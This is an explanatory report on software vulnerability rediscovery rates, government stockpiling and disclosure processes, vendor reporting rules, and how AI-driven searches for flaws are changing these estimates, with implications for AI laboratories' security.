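Neither study had access to a government's stockpile, but a group called the Shadow Brokers exposed part of one when it published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, which would make the rediscovery rate 20%. They are right to advise scepticism, because one in five is statistically compatible with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 70%.

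### What these rates add up to over several years

If a secret flaw has the same chance r of rediscovery every year, its chance of still being secret after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the two rates from BUSBY's records and to 20%, the top of the range in the original abstract by Herr and colleagues. The last row shows what happened to BUSBY's 127 flaws.

| Annual rate | Secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Mean private life |
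|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% | 17 years |
| 13.5% | 87% | 48% | 23% | 6.9 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 4.5 years |
| BUSBY's flaws | 79% | 50% | 20% | – |

A small difference in the annual rate becomes large over ten years. The package server flaw stayed secret for four years and ten months after someone first discovered it, which would not be unusual at any of these rates.

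The number of secret flaws matters as much as the number of years. Suppose a laboratory's software contains ten flaws that various groups are keeping secret. If each flaw has a 5.7% chance of being found by someone else within a year, the chance that at least one is found in that time is 44%, and it rises to 89% if the chance for each flaw is 20%.

All of this assumes a constant rate and independent discoveries. The rate is only roughly constant. In BUSBY's records, about 21% of secret flaws became public in their first year, but only 9% to 13% did in each of the next four. Ablon and Bogart considered the rate steady enough for an exponential curve, given their small sample, but they also noted a sharp early decline that the curve misses.

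The rate probably declines partly because any stock contains both easy and hard flaws. Suppose half the flaws in a stock are easy, with a 35% chance of rediscovery each year, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The rate in the first year is 20%. After five years, most of the easy flaws are public and the rate has dropped to about 9%, but 44% of the original stock is still secret, compared with 33% in the table. After ten years, the share is 31% instead of 11%. A high rate in the first year therefore doesn't show that the whole stock will soon be public. A flaw that has stayed secret for years is also more likely than a new one to stay secret for another year.

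The assumption that discoveries are independent is more doubtful. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that disclosing one flaw draws others to the same part of the code. A new search tool also makes discoveries cluster, because many people start using it at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years before Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other. If the chance of a second discovery were a steady 20% a year, it would be about 0.4% in any given week. Heartbleed is famous partly because of this coincidence, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the cluster of rediscoveries in the first month for Chrome and Android fits the same pattern.

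When discoveries cluster, someone else is less likely to find any of the laboratory's ten secret flaws in a given year, but more likely to find several at once.

### Whether AI has made the 2017 rates obsolete

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching for flaws, with help from fuzzers and similar tools. BUSBY's records end in March 2016, and the bug reports end in 2017. AI systems have since made large programs much easier to search, so the studies' rates are probably too low for software that many people now search with AI.

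Suppose 20 teams search a program independently, and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular secret flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 18%. If better tools raise each team's chance to 5%, the combined chance becomes 64%. But teams that use the same AI model may find and miss the same flaws, which would lower the combined chance. Someone who stockpiles flaws can also run the commonly used tools on the same code to learn which of the stockpiled flaws those tools miss.

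Microsoft's MDASH system found 96% of the known flaws in one Windows component, which gives some idea of how much AI and human searches overlap. If secret flaws were equally easy to find, one such search would find nearly all of them. They are probably harder to find, because a stockpile consists of flaws that public searches have missed.

More recent cases also suggest a higher rate. In November 2026, several teams independently found the same flaw in the web server nginx, and two teams likewise found the same flaws in PHP. At 5.7% a year, someone else would find only about one secret flaw in 200 in any given month.

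Such cases still can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has counted the flaws that only one team found. If teams around the world find 2,000 flaws in a month, and each has a one in 200 chance of being found by a second team, there would be about ten coincidences without any change in the rate, and those ten would get most of the attention. The teams may also have had a common reason to look at nginx at that time. Their success would then be weak evidence of how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret.

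Google reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had a zero-day developed with AI. The case is relevant to the harmful kind of rediscovery because criminals don't report the flaws they find, and neither of the 2017 studies could have detected such a discovery until the flaw became public. But it is a rediscovery only if someone else already knew about the flaw, and anyone keeping it secret would have had no reason to say so. AI also raises the rediscovery rate only if it helps find flaws, whereas help with writing an exploit shortens a step that took BUSBY a median of 22 days.

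Measuring today's rate would require a dated list of secret flaws that includes the ones nobody else has found. A list as long as BUSBY's would be enough to distinguish the rates in the table, since a year of observation would yield about 12 rediscoveries if the rate were 5.7% and about 41 if it were 20%. Ablon and Bogart suggested repeating their analysis on similar data after about ten years, which would be in 2027.

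## What government stockpiles do to defenders

The outside group that kept the package server's flaw secret for almost five years could have been an intelligence agency. Agencies in many countries stockpile flaws for spying, military operations or police work instead of reporting them to the software's makers.

During the Cold War, such secrets did little harm to defenders. The Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so the United States could break it without a significant trade-off, according to the security analysis site OODA Loop. Today rival governments run Windows, Linux and much of the same network equipment. A government that keeps a Linux flaw secret to spy on a foreign ministry also leaves that flaw unpatched in its own ministries, banks and AI laboratories.

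### How states obtain undisclosed flaws

Many states do their own vulnerability research. In early 2017, US intelligence officials told Congress that more than 30 countries were acquiring offensive cyber capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), which reported the figure, warned that several of these countries were probably keeping zero-days without any procedure for weighing the harm to other users.

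States also buy flaws from brokers and specialised firms. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had budgeted about $25 million for such purchases that year. A buyer can't be sure the seller hasn't sold the same flaw to another government.

Some governments buy finished spyware instead and never learn which flaws it uses. Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* notes that in 2025 spyware vendors overtook states as the top group on Google's list of those exploiting zero-days. Governments are these vendors' main customers, so the change probably reflects a shift in who builds the tools more than in who wants them.

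When a government buys the use of a hacking tool without the technical details of the flaw it exploits, the software's maker may also never learn of the flaw. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a dead terrorist in San Bernardino, California. The Christian Science Monitor argued that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw, but the FBI said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review.

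The remaining routes use the software's maker to get flaws that other people found. A state can require makers to report flaws before a fix is ready, as China has done since 2021, or it can break into a maker's network and copy the list of flaws awaiting repair.

### How the US decides what to keep

In the early 2000s, the director of the NSA decided which software flaws the agency kept secret. A government-wide procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, took effect in February 2010. A presidential review group later found that agencies were disclosing too few flaws. The White House then put its National Security Council in charge of the process, according to the privacy group EPIC. The public saw the rules only in 2016, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

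The current public version of the rules is a charter from November 2017. It gives the decision to an Equities Review Board with members from ten departments and agencies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat.

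If a US agency had found the package server's flaw in March 2021, it would have sent the secretariat a description and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it. The secretariat has one working day to tell the other members. They have five working days to say whether they agree, and any who disagree have seven to seek a consensus with the agency that found the flaw. The board, which meets monthly, considers any cases still in dispute. If its members can't agree, they vote, and a member that loses can contest the result at a higher level. If the decision is to disclose, the agency should tell the maker within seven working days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the case every year.

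The members weigh four kinds of interest:

- **Defence.** They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely an adversary is to find the flaw. They also estimate whether the maker would fix it and whether enough users would install the fix to outweigh the help that the fix gives attackers.
- **Intelligence, military and police work.** They consider what the flaw has already yielded, what it might yield, and whether another method would do as well.
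- **Relations with industry.** They consider the damage if companies learned that the government had known.
- **Relations with other countries.** They consider the same risk for allies and partners.

The charter has no formula for combining these, so two boards could look at the same facts and reach different decisions.

Several kinds of flaw never reach a vote. According to the charter, as quoted by CERT/CC, a flaw must be "both newly discovered and not publicly known", and it counts as new only if it was discovered after 16 February 2010. The process also excludes poor configurations and products that lack security features by design. The most important exception covers flaws subject to agreements with partners or tied to sensitive operations. An agency reports these directly to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. The details are in a classified annex.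 A government that buys a flaw under a confidentiality agreement, or receives it from an ally, may therefore be able to keep it without any debate about how this affects other people who run the software.

Published counts are rare. In 2015 the NSA claimed it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. It gave no total, and the figure doesn't show how long the agency used a flaw before reporting it. A later unclassified report listed 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023, ten of them from cases the board had already considered in earlier years. The report did not include the number of flaws the government kept.

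Estimates of the stockpile's size vary widely. In an interview before he left the White House, Michael Daniel, who oversaw the disclosure process there, denied that the government had stockpiled flaws "in huge numbers", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*. A former NSA operator told The Washington Post that the agency had "hundreds" and had disclosed none of them. Jason Healey estimated in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a 2016 Columbia University study, that the arsenal held dozens. He relied on public statements and leaks, so his estimate is informed guesswork, but nobody outside the government has a much better one.

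Reformers have mostly asked for more openness. Third Way, a Washington think tank, listed seven steps to make the process more transparent and accountable while preserving the government's flexibility. Britain has gone a little further than the United States on oversight. Its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, follows a similar process, which an outside commissioner has overseen since 2022.

### "Nobody but us"

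When the NSA weighs whether to keep a flaw, it considers who else could use it. It calls a flaw that only the United States can exploit NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that still takes "four acres of Cray computers" to exploit. If no other country has such computers, nobody else can use the weakness against Americans. Hayden saw no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed.

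This reasoning is most convincing when exploiting a weakness requires something rivals cannot easily copy, such as a supercomputer or access to an undersea cable. Few software flaws require anything like that. Anyone who notices the forgotten case in the package server's permission check can use it, so the only protection is that nobody else has noticed it. The reasoning is even weaker for a flaw the government bought, because at least the seller also knows about it.

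Even a flaw that only the holder of a secret can exploit can pass into someone else's control. One of the planted flaws that Lohn describes, a subtle change to the encryption in Juniper's ScreenOS, involved Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had championed as a standard. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose a certain constant in Dual EC could arrange to predict its output, and so read traffic that relied on it. Dual EC looks like a perfect NOBUS design, because only the holder of a secret number can use this weakness. Juniper's product used its own constant, but in 2012 an intruder replaced it with another, and from then on the intruder was presumably the one who could read the traffic.

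The Shadow Brokers' first release of NSA tools, in August 2016, showed that the agency had kept flaws that fell far short of this standard. Healey notes that the tools worked against Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet security products that American companies used widely. The Christian Science Monitor concluded that, under the policy of the time, the NSA almost certainly should have disclosed the Cisco flaw.

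### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a computer without a password or any action by the user. Former NSA employees told The Washington Post that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen it.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
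|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. NotPetya looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The US government attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

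Both attacks have become standard evidence in the debate about stockpiles. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses them to illustrate the risks of buying, keeping and using zero-days. But neither attack used a zero-day, because Microsoft had released the fix weeks earlier. Three separate failures contributed to the damage.

Secrecy did its harm before 14 March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. For about five years before that, no Windows user could have protected a computer by updating it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it freely. There is no public proof that anyone did, but there is evidence that attackers used a closely related flaw that Microsoft fixed on the same day. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group it called Buckeye, which others have linked to China, had been using that related flaw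 since 2016 along with a variant of an NSA tool. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tool after seeing the NSA use it in an attack. CERT/CC says more generally that keeping a flaw in order to exploit it creates a chance that others will observe the attack.

The leak let anyone download an expensive, secret exploit for free. Skilled attackers could have worked out the flaw by comparing the versions of Windows from before and after the 14 March patch. But building a reliable exploit from that comparison takes more skill than copying one, and WannaCry came only 28 days after the leak. Hayden, who had defended the NSA after Snowden's disclosures, said that he could not defend an agency that holds powerful tools but fails to protect them.

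Microsoft had published a fix two months before WannaCry, but the attack still had many victims because every computer it infected through EternalBlue lacked the fix. Some ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft published a fix only after the attack had begun. Better patching would have prevented only part of the damage from NotPetya, which also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others. Once inside a company, it could therefore reach machines that had every update.

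An earlier report from the NSA would probably have reduced all three. If the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, the thieves would have stolen an exploit for a flaw that had been fixed years before. Many of the computers that had missed two months of updates in 2017 would surely have had the fix by then. Some would still have been unprotected, since a few organisations go years without updating anything.

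The case also shows the risk of theft, which rediscovery rates leave out. Suppose an agency holds 50 flaws, outsiders find 5.7% of them (about three) in a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone steals the whole collection. On average, theft would expose 2.5 flaws a year, nearly as many as rediscovery. But rediscoveries usually come a few at a time, whereas a theft exposes all 50 at once, and software makers then have to rush to fix them.

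### Reporting duties in China and the EU

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, require a maker that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to report flaws to public authorities, and even sooner, but it covers far fewer flaws.

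| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | September 2021 | September 2026 |
| Flaws to report | All that the maker learns of in its products | Those that attackers are already exploiting |
| Deadline | Two days | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| Recipient | Industry ministry, which shares reports with the police ministry and the national response team | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
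| Limits on publication | Generally none before a fix, and no details to foreign organisations other than the maker | Response teams may delay passing a report on for security reasons |

In the case of the package server, the Chinese rule would have put the details in the ministry's hands by 3 January 2026, two days after the researcher's report. A state agency with access to them would have had nearly three months to use the flaw before the fix. The EU reporting duty, had it already applied, would have required the maker to report the flaw only if it had reliable evidence of an attack.

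China's government presents its mandatory vulnerability-reporting rule as defensive, and early reports can help a state protect its own networks. But in 2017 Zhou Hongyi, a Chinese security executive, called vulnerabilities "a national strategic resource," according to a report for the Atlantic Council. The researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in 2023 that reports reached the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, through the national response team. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in zero-day attacks from China. The timing fits, but China's hackers were improving anyway, and nobody has publicly traced a flaw all the way from a mandatory report to an attack.

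The rule also affects people who find flaws in other makers' software. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business followed ordinary coordinated disclosure and reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, to its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told it promptly. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in a training framework now has a strong reason to tell the state early.

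In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against its 24-hour deadline for reporting exploited vulnerabilities. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal and the agencies themselves could misuse. The final text kept the deadline but let response teams hold back reports in particularly sensitive cases.

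The letter's concern applies less to a list that contains only flaws under attack, because at least one attacker already has each flaw and the victims gain from a quick warning. But other attackers who obtained the list would learn which flaws are worth exploiting. The damage from a theft would depend on how much technical detail makers report in the first 24 hours. An early warning that gives only the product's name and the fact that it is under attack would be of little use to a thief.

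### Stealing a maker's list of unfixed flaws

The American company F5 sells BIG-IP, equipment that distributes incoming requests among an organisation's servers. On 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that hackers working for a state had been inside its network for a long time and had copied files from the system where it develops BIG-IP. The files included some source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed.

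F5 had discovered the intrusion on 9 August. The US Justice Department allowed the company to delay its announcement, and F5 released fixes for more than 40 flaws on the day it disclosed the intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to update their most exposed F5 products within a week. F5 said it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws and no attacks that used the stolen information. Outside firms that examined F5's software found no sign that the intruders had altered it.

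An intruder who steals such a list does not have to find any flaws, and the maker's engineers have already checked that they are real. But the maker is working on every flaw on the list, so each is useful only until the fix is out and customers install it. For the package server, a thief would have three months before the fix, plus another three at the laboratory that updated on 1 July. Stolen source code stays useful for longer because an intruder can search it for flaws that the maker doesn't know about, and AI tools make such searches easier.

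A theft from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, gives a better idea of how quickly the entries expire. Mozilla announced in 2015 that an intruder had used a stolen password to read its private bug reports, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these flaws in the released browser when the intruder read the reports. Some of the other ten remained unfixed for only a few days, but one stayed open for 335 days. Mozilla believed that the intruder had used one flaw from the reports to attack Firefox users.

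An AI laboratory's customers probably reach its inference servers through equipment like BIG-IP. The laboratory can't prevent a break-in at the equipment's maker, but it can ask how quickly the maker fixes reported flaws, and it can treat the equipment as a machine that an attacker may already know how to enter.

### The arguments for keeping and for disclosing

One argument for keeping some flaws secret is that agencies use them to follow terrorist groups and foreign militaries. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States and Britain have openly discussed cyber operations against ISIS. Breaking into one suspect's phone also does less harm to everyone else than weakening the encryption on all phones. Dave Aitel, who had worked for the NSA, and Matt Tait, who had worked for GCHQ, argued that American operations already face tighter limits than those of rival countries. According to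 Fortune (2016), they believe the equities process puts the United States at a disadvantage. If rivals keep their own flaws secret whatever Washington does, disclosure seems to mean giving up a capability that they retain.

Disclosure may also protect few people, because the low rediscovery rate in BUSBY's collection suggests that few other attackers know of the same flaw or will soon find it. Disclosure also reveals the flaw to attackers, so users who never install the fix can end up worse off than if the government had said nothing.

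The case for disclosure is that one fix can protect many people. If an agency reports a Linux kernel flaw to the maintainers, their fix becomes available to hospitals, power companies and every AI laboratory that runs Linux in its cluster. While the agency keeps the flaw secret, these organizations bear a risk that they did not agree to and usually never learn about. AI developers have a particular interest in disclosure because the foreign agencies most likely to want model weights are also the most likely to hold similar stockpiles.

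The agency also has to guess how likely it is that a rival holds the same flaw, which is the number that matters most. It knows what the flaw is worth to itself, but rivals keep their stockpiles secret too. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has a reason to assume that nobody else has it. The agency may also lose control of the secret, as happened with EternalBlue.

The NSA has sometimes decided that a flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, that the NSA had reported to it. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* notes the praise the agency received but expresses doubt that the case settled the conflict between offence and defence. One disclosed flaw is weak evidence about the flaws that stayed secret.

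Whether a government should disclose a flaw depends mainly on where the software runs. If only one foreign army uses a product, disclosing a flaw in it protects almost nobody at home and may end a valuable source of intelligence. But the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the drivers for common accelerators run in so many important systems at home that a flaw would have to be extraordinarily useful, or very hard for anyone else to exploit, to justify keeping it secret. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for secrecy for most of the software in an AI cluster, but a laboratory has no way of knowing whether a government has decided otherwise.

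### A process designed for scarce flaws

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities requires changes to how the United States decides which flaws to keep secret, and in the subtitle they call for moving beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Their view carries some weight because Daniel once ran the process and Healey has studied it for a decade.

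Volume is a problem because the charter has the board meet only once a month. The 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023 averaged about three a month. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io. Most such flaws go straight to the software's makers, not to the board. But if government agencies used similar tools and submitted just 1,000 disputed flaws a year, the board would have to discuss about 83 at each meeting, which would take nearly 21 hours at 15 minutes per flaw.

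AI may also make stockpiled flaws less valuable. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) raises the possibility that faster discovery will leave agencies with fewer usable exploits. *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, by Chang Che, goes further, describing a shift from scarce zero-days that governments hoarded to abundant ones that any educated user of AI can find. If Che is right, a review every 12 months is far too slow, because a sound NOBUS judgement could become wrong within a few months.

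The PHP flaws of 2026 give some support to this view. Researchers found them with AI in August and told the maintainers, who spent two months on a fix. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* reports that Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public. That attacker may have found them independently or learned of them through a leak. Either way, an agency that had hoped to keep the flaws to itself could not have done so.

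The government could change the equities process to handle more flaws. It could automatically disclose any flaw that a widely available AI model can find, leaving the board only the harder cases. It could also give each retained flaw an expiry date, so that an agency would have to make a new case for keeping it every few months. Either rule would save time and would probably shift the balance towards disclosure. Aitel and Tait's objection would then apply more strongly, since rivals would face no such rule. Releasing hundreds of flaws at once would also add to the backlog at many software makers, which already have more AI-found flaws than they can fix.

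### Gold Eagle

The US government's main response to the flood so far concerns flaws that it wants fixed. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings, and help prioritize repairs. The administration launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle, with voluntary participation. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

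Reports enter through VINCE, a platform CERT/CC already uses to coordinate disclosure. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and CERT/CC's analysts then work with the makers. According to law-firm guidance on Mondaq, Gold Eagle does not replace makers' own disclosure programmes or the existing channels for reporting an attack.

Specialists who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch saw the most promise in the last step, telling people about fixes. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it could tell a water company, for example, which update to install first. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports before they reached overworked maintainers. She was more doubtful about coordinating the search for vulnerabilities, because researchers elsewhere will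 keep examining whatever software they like.

Capacity is another concern. Moussouris said CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. CISA is also under strain, with its response team handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in at all and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. Critics also objected to the choice of the Treasury, which has little experience with software flaws and few ties to the people who find and fix them.

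Gold Eagle depends on companies sharing what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, names industry participation as one of its biggest challenges. Companies want to know what protection they get when they report. The main federal law that shields companies from liability for sharing such information was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Mondaq advised participants to seek contractual protection in case Congress did not renew it.

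The NSA's part in the clearinghouse may also discourage some companies from sharing flaws. The law firm Steptoe lists the agency's director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse under the order, and Inside Privacy says the order directed the Treasury to consult the Defense Department through the same director. The NSA has a legitimate defensive role, and the clearinghouse's assigned tasks all concern finding and repairing flaws. But the agency also exploits flaws and runs the secretariat that handles decisions about whether to keep them secret. *Policy Pulse* criticizes the order for setting out no disclosure pathway for what AI models discover. A firm rule against using submitted flaws offensively, and a deadline for telling the maker, would make it easier for AI laboratories to share their findings.

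Moussouris also warned that a central collection of unfixed flaws is an attractive target, because one break-in could give an attacker what would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand software projects. A successful attack on VINCE could expose flaws in products from many companies, rather than just one as in the F5 theft, and some of those flaws could be far from fixed. VINCE's operators could limit the damage by deleting technical details as soon as a product's maker has them and by storing reports about different products separately.

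## Whether searching for flaws uses them up

Each flaw that developers fix leaves attackers one fewer to use, but how much that helps depends on how many remain. Fixing five flaws halves an attacker's choice in a program that contains ten, but makes no practical difference in one that contains 10,000.

It also depends on how quickly developers add new flaws. Suppose they add ten a year to a program, and people find and fix 10% of the existing stock each year. The stock settles at 100, because at that level the ten fixed each year match the ten added. In general:

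long-run stock = flaws added per year / share of the stock fixed per year

A tool that raises the share fixed to 30% brings the stock down to about 33, and it stays there as long as people keep searching that hard. Halving the number of new flaws has the same long-run effect as doubling the share fixed.

### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that searching for flaws was making software safer. If searching uses flaws up, reports of flaws in a release should become rarer as the release ages. Rescorla tested this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no convincing decline in any of them. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and found a clear decline in reports only for flaws from 1999.

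Pooling all 1,391 usable records did produce a downward trend. But the records came mostly from a six-year period, too short to include many slow discoveries, so the pooled data exaggerate the decline. Even at that exaggerated rate, finding half of the flaws would take years. The paper gives this half-life as about 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another, while its fitted exponential curve implies 2.8. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that searching had hardly reduced the supply of undiscovered flaws.

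Disclosing a flaw also has a cost, because it tells every attacker about it. Rescorla writes C_pub for the damage attackers do once a flaw is public, and C_priv for the damage a secret finder does before that. If p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, disclosing it reduces the expected damage only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

About half of BUSBY's flaws became public within five years. If p is also one half, disclosure is worthwhile only if the secret attacks would do more damage than the public ones. If p is 20%, the secret attacks would have to do more than four times as much damage. Rescorla expected them to do less damage than public attacks, because people notice when many attackers use a flaw.

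An AI laboratory might get a different answer from the same formula. If it installs fixes within a day, it suffers little from public attacks, but one undetected theft of model weights could be a disaster. Rescorla added up the damage to everyone who runs the software, most of whom install fixes slowly. He also limited his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and allowed that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

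### Evidence of depletion in OpenBSD

Rescorla's database did not record when each flaw entered the code, so he had to infer it from the earliest version listed as affected. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, had better data because they traced 140 flaws through the source history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Of these, 87 were already in the version released in May 1998, at the start of the study. Nobody could add flaws to that version later, so it is a good place to look for depletion.

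Over the next seven and a half years, reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and one fitted acceptably. Based on that model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

A method from wildlife biology gives a rough check. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) describes catching frogs in two hunts of equal length, without putting any back. If the hunts catch n₁ and n₂ frogs, and each catches the same share of the frogs still in the pond, the original number is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). Catches of 78 and 57 imply about 290 frogs. The same formula applied to OpenBSD's 58 and 28 gives 112 old flaws, with about 26 left. The two estimates of how many flaws remained are far apart, but both suggest that people had found most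 of the old ones.

It is a big assumption that people searched equally hard throughout. If only half as many people were examining OpenBSD in the later years, reports would have halved without any depletion. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure search effort. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More fixes may require more people, but the number of fixes could equally be a measure of effort. The estimates for OpenBSD also changed as the data improved. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found an earlier and faster decline than Ozment and Schechter did a year later.

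OpenBSD is also an unusually favourable case because its code changes slowly. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied were unchanged since 1998. Searching old code helps less in a program that developers rewrite every few years. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. The improvement seems to have come from finding more flaws rather than adding fewer.

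### Sparse, dense or uneven

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, asked whether software flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix helps, and it may also remove a flaw that a rival government could have exploited. If they are plentiful, two governments' stockpiles will hardly overlap, so fixing the flaws in one will leave the other mostly intact.

Dan Geer, a security researcher, thought software flaws were sparse enough to buy up. In a 2014 speech that he quotes in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, he proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for every flaw on the market and publish them all. High prices would attract more people to the search, and publication would make rivals' stockpiles worthless. Geer accepted that if flaws were dense, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software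 makers. He added that machine-written code might change his analysis, but he couldn't yet say in which direction.

Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, but some were much easier to find than others. People who search the same program tend to find the same easy flaws, so fixing those helps even if thousands of harder ones remain. He therefore favoured tools and coding practices that remove whole classes of flaw.

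Searching may use up the flaws in some software but not in others. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that intensive work can make flaws scarce in one program, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but that the world has so much code, changing so fast, that flaws never become scarce overall. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further, concluding that any modern deployed software always has more flaws to find.

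For an AI laboratory, the useful number is how many flaws an attacker could find with the money they are willing to spend. Fixing the flaws that are cheapest to find raises the cost of finding another, even if the total number of flaws is unknown. But better search tools lower that cost, and it fell sharply in 2026.

### What the 2026 searches found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its Mythos model to search open-source programs for flaws. The model first rates every file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then work through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code, tests for suspected flaws by running the program in a container cut off from the internet, and reports any it finds. Another copy then checks whether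 each reported flaw is real and important.

This turned up a flaw in OpenBSD network code that developers added in 1998. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely. It combines two mistakes, one of them normally harmless by itself, and this may be why reviewers missed it for 27 years. The flaw was in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. If there were 40 findings in total, the average cost would be under $500 each. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

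FFmpeg, the audio and video library, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Several hundred runs on it cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, including one that had been in a popular video decoder for 16 years despite years of fuzzing and human review. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a security flaw in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical, because they think it would be hard to exploit.

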